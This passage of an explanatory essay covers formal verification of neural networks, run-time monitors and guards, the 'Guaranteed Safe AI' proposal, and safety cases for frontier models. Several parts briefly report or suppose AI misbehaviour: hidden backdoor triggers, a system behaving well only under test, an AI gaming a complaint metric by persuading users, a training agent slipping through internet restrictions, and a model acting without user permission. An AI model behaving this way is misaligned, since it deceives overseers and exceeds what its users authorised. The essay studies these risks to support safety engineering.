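Researchers have tried learning the missing condition from examples. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues worked with an Audi network that takes images of the road and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Since they couldn't define a bend in terms of pixels, they trained a second network to recognise one from the values in the first network's late layers. A verifier then searched for late-layer values at which the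 second network reports a right bend and the first suggests steering far left.

A verifier that considers every possible image always finds violations, but these are textureless images that no camera would record. Cheng and colleagues therefore considered only the range of internal values that the network produced on its training images, which came from one stretch of a German motorway. A run-time monitor has to raise a warning when the values leave that range.

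The researchers proved the property about steering far left, but could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on a bend. The proof also assumes that the second network recognises every bend. If 2% of all pictures show a bend that it misses, the guarantee holds for only 98% of pictures. Engineers have to estimate that 2% from samples, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the sampling.

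The same approach would probably work worse for pedestrians. When the researchers tried to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes, the second network did little better than chance. They suspect that the late layers discard information that the first network doesn't need to produce its output. This is a problem for safety, because engineers want to catch networks that ignore pedestrians.

### Errors in the specification

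Even when people can specify a task, the specification may contain mistakes. In Muehlhauser's 2014 interview *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, Schumann, who wrote the mathematical appendix to NASA's 2002 guide, said he would assume that any reasonably complex software has at least as many bugs in its specification as in its code. In his experience, a logical formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug.

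He offers this as a judgement and cites no count of bugs, but the ACAS Xu work contains an example. Katz and colleagues decided that one property was wrong when 35 of 36 networks violated it.

Schumann had helped develop a system that generates aerospace software along with a proof of its safety. Its code generator and theorem prover were too large to verify, so a small, trusted program checked each proof. Engineers still had to trust the safety policy and the formulas describing the subject, which he calls the system's practical bottleneck.

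He therefore recommends combining proof with testing and run-time monitoring. A proof that a program never writes outside its allotted memory covers every input, so engineers can test less for that fault, but they shouldn't stop testing. Tests can cover only some inputs, so a monitor should react to behaviour nobody foresaw, whether from a hidden bug or an unexpected environment.

Combining proof, testing and monitoring makes sense because each method can expose a different mistake. A test pilot may object to behaviour that the specification allows, and a monitor can detect that an assumption behind the proof no longer holds, as in the Audi example. But if the property to prove, the expected test results and the monitor's alarm limit all come from the same wrong requirement, a faulty system can pass all three checks.

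Schumann gives an example of a failure outside the software. Researchers had formally specified and analysed TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners. Two aircraft still collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. Schumann says that predicting how people behave in systems that combine people and software is a big unsolved problem.

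### Specify the car, guard the network or forbid the worst

One way to work around a missing specification is to specify the whole system, as Bak and Tran did. A requirement such as "the car never hits a pedestrian" still refers to pedestrians, but in a simulated street every person's position is known, so engineers can state the requirement as a minimum distance.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 7.5 metres before braking and 18.75 while braking, about 26 in all. Engineers can prove that it stops for anyone standing in its path, provided that the detector reports the person at least 30 metres away. The proof assumes that the detector will do so, a condition nobody could formalise. It is still useful because it replaces a vague demand for good detection with a number that engineers can test.

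Another answer, proposed by Rushby, is to leave the network unverified and add monitors that check the system's behaviour against written safety rules, such as a highway code, and take over when it breaks one. He argues that checking behaviour is much easier than producing it. A monitor only has to make sure that nothing is in the way, so it doesn't have to find the lane or tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. He thinks such monitors would have prevented the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle.

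The benefit follows from a theory Rushby developed with Littlewood. Roughly, the probability that the main system and monitor fail together is at most the main system's failure probability times the probability that the monitor has a fault. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a one in ten chance of being faulty, the bound is one failure in 10,000 demands. Rushby's slides describe this as a product of reliabilities, but multiplying reliabilities would make the combination less reliable than the main system alone. The calculation assumes that a fault-free monitor detects every dangerous situation and always has a safe action available.

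For road vehicles, the first of those assumptions is doubtful. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard that perceives other road users is hard to build without machine learning. They suggest layers of guards, in which simpler or different systems monitor the more complicated ones, with conventional software at the bottom. A guard that stops for any object would also brake for a plastic bag, and Rushby warns that false alarms can be dangerous as well as annoying.

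The remaining option is to list only what must never happen. This suits devices with a narrow function, such as a DNA synthesiser that must refuse to make certain pathogens. But a harmful sequence missing from the list would pass. Such requirements also don't ensure that a system is useful. A car that never moves would meet a requirement not to run anyone over, so engineers need further requirements to rule out systems that are safe because they do nothing.

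### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to general-purpose AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- A verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

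Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, is among the 17 authors. For a general system, the world model plays the same role as the flight equations in Bak and Tran's analysis. Without a world model, a verifier can check only the AI's outputs, not their effects.

Their case begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer could hide a trigger for bad behaviour that testers have practically no chance of finding, and an advanced system might behave well only when it detects a test. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers already knew what a bridge must not do.

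The proposal acknowledges that the specification is harder for AI. Its example is the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the listener and the world, so a formal version would need a very detailed world model. Engineers could require instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

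A simple measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. If developers defined harmful advice as advice that leads to complaints, a system could meet the requirement by persuading people not to complain. Developers can also try to learn the specification from human choices, but even unlimited data may fit several sets of preferences. The learned specification is also usually as hard to read as the network it is meant to check.

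An imperfect world model weakens the guarantee too. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%. For a system that acts once a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. Reaching 99.9% over the same period requires an ε of about one in a million.

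Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but it doesn't make them accurate. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to predict the course of only one harmful plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every way harm could occur.

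Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal "speculative". They agree that testing isn't enough, but think avoiding faults in an AI system would require an understanding of its workings that nobody currently has. They prefer to assume that the system will fail and to surround it with guards.

They also warn against drawing the boundary of a system too narrowly, because many disasters result from unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly. An AI that uses language becomes closely involved with people and institutions, so a world model could easily leave out something that matters. For example, other researchers who analysed a tool that monitors drug prescriptions found social and organisational hazards that nobody had recognised.

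The two positions are closer than the word "speculative" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check each output instead of the AI itself, so the AI can remain opaque. Used this way, the verifier is a guard that enforces a very ambitious specification. The critics' alternative relies partly on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this doesn't directly apply when the harm is irreversible, which is the case that most worries Dalrymple and colleagues.

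### What cheaper proofs would change

Proofs about software take a lot of specialised labour. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. They describe a system that reads mathematical texts, translates the statements into formal language and tries to prove them. A program of a few hundred lines would check each proof.

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the English requirement it was translated from. Suppose an AI translates "the car stops for every pedestrian" as "the car stops for every object that the detector labels as a pedestrian". The proof may be easy and correct, but if the detector never labels anything as a pedestrian, the car satisfies the formal statement even if it never stops. Someone who reads only the English sentence would think the car was safe.

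AI can also help with the specification by suggesting requirements, criticising them, or looking for cases on which two versions of the specification disagree. A person may find it hard to judge a long formula but easy to say whether a car should stop for someone on a scooter or lying in the road. Working through such cases makes errors easier to find, but a person still has to decide each case and can consider only those the AI presents.

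Making proofs easier to produce should therefore help most where a full reference already exists. One example in the proposal is translating a program from one language to another, where the old program serves as the specification for the new one, as Zakrzewski's table did for his network.

The 2026 verification competition fits this pattern, because people supplied the properties that the AI-written verifier had to prove. It is unconfirmed how much AI has reduced the effort needed for proofs for whole systems, or whether anyone has built a guaranteed safe version of a general-purpose model.

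### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have turned to safety cases, which don't require a formal specification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to release for a particular kind of use. A proof can be part of that evidence, along with tests, monitoring and limits on what the system can access.

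In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

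OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, contain it during training, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor it for misbehaviour. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alarm in time, training should pause automatically.

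In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi didn't know whether this would be enough but thought that doing it fully would go far beyond current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

Certification requires acceptance by an outside regulator, so a review by a company's own managers does not qualify. OpenAI later proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce those levels and what role governments would have.

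Two problems OpenAI had in 2026 show where a specification would help. In one, an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. "No training process can reach the public internet" is an exact requirement for any model, and engineers can check the surrounding network and software against it. In the other, OpenAI found through testing that a model called GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and held the model back partly for that reason. What a user has authorised depends on what the user meant, so it is harder to write as an exact requirement.
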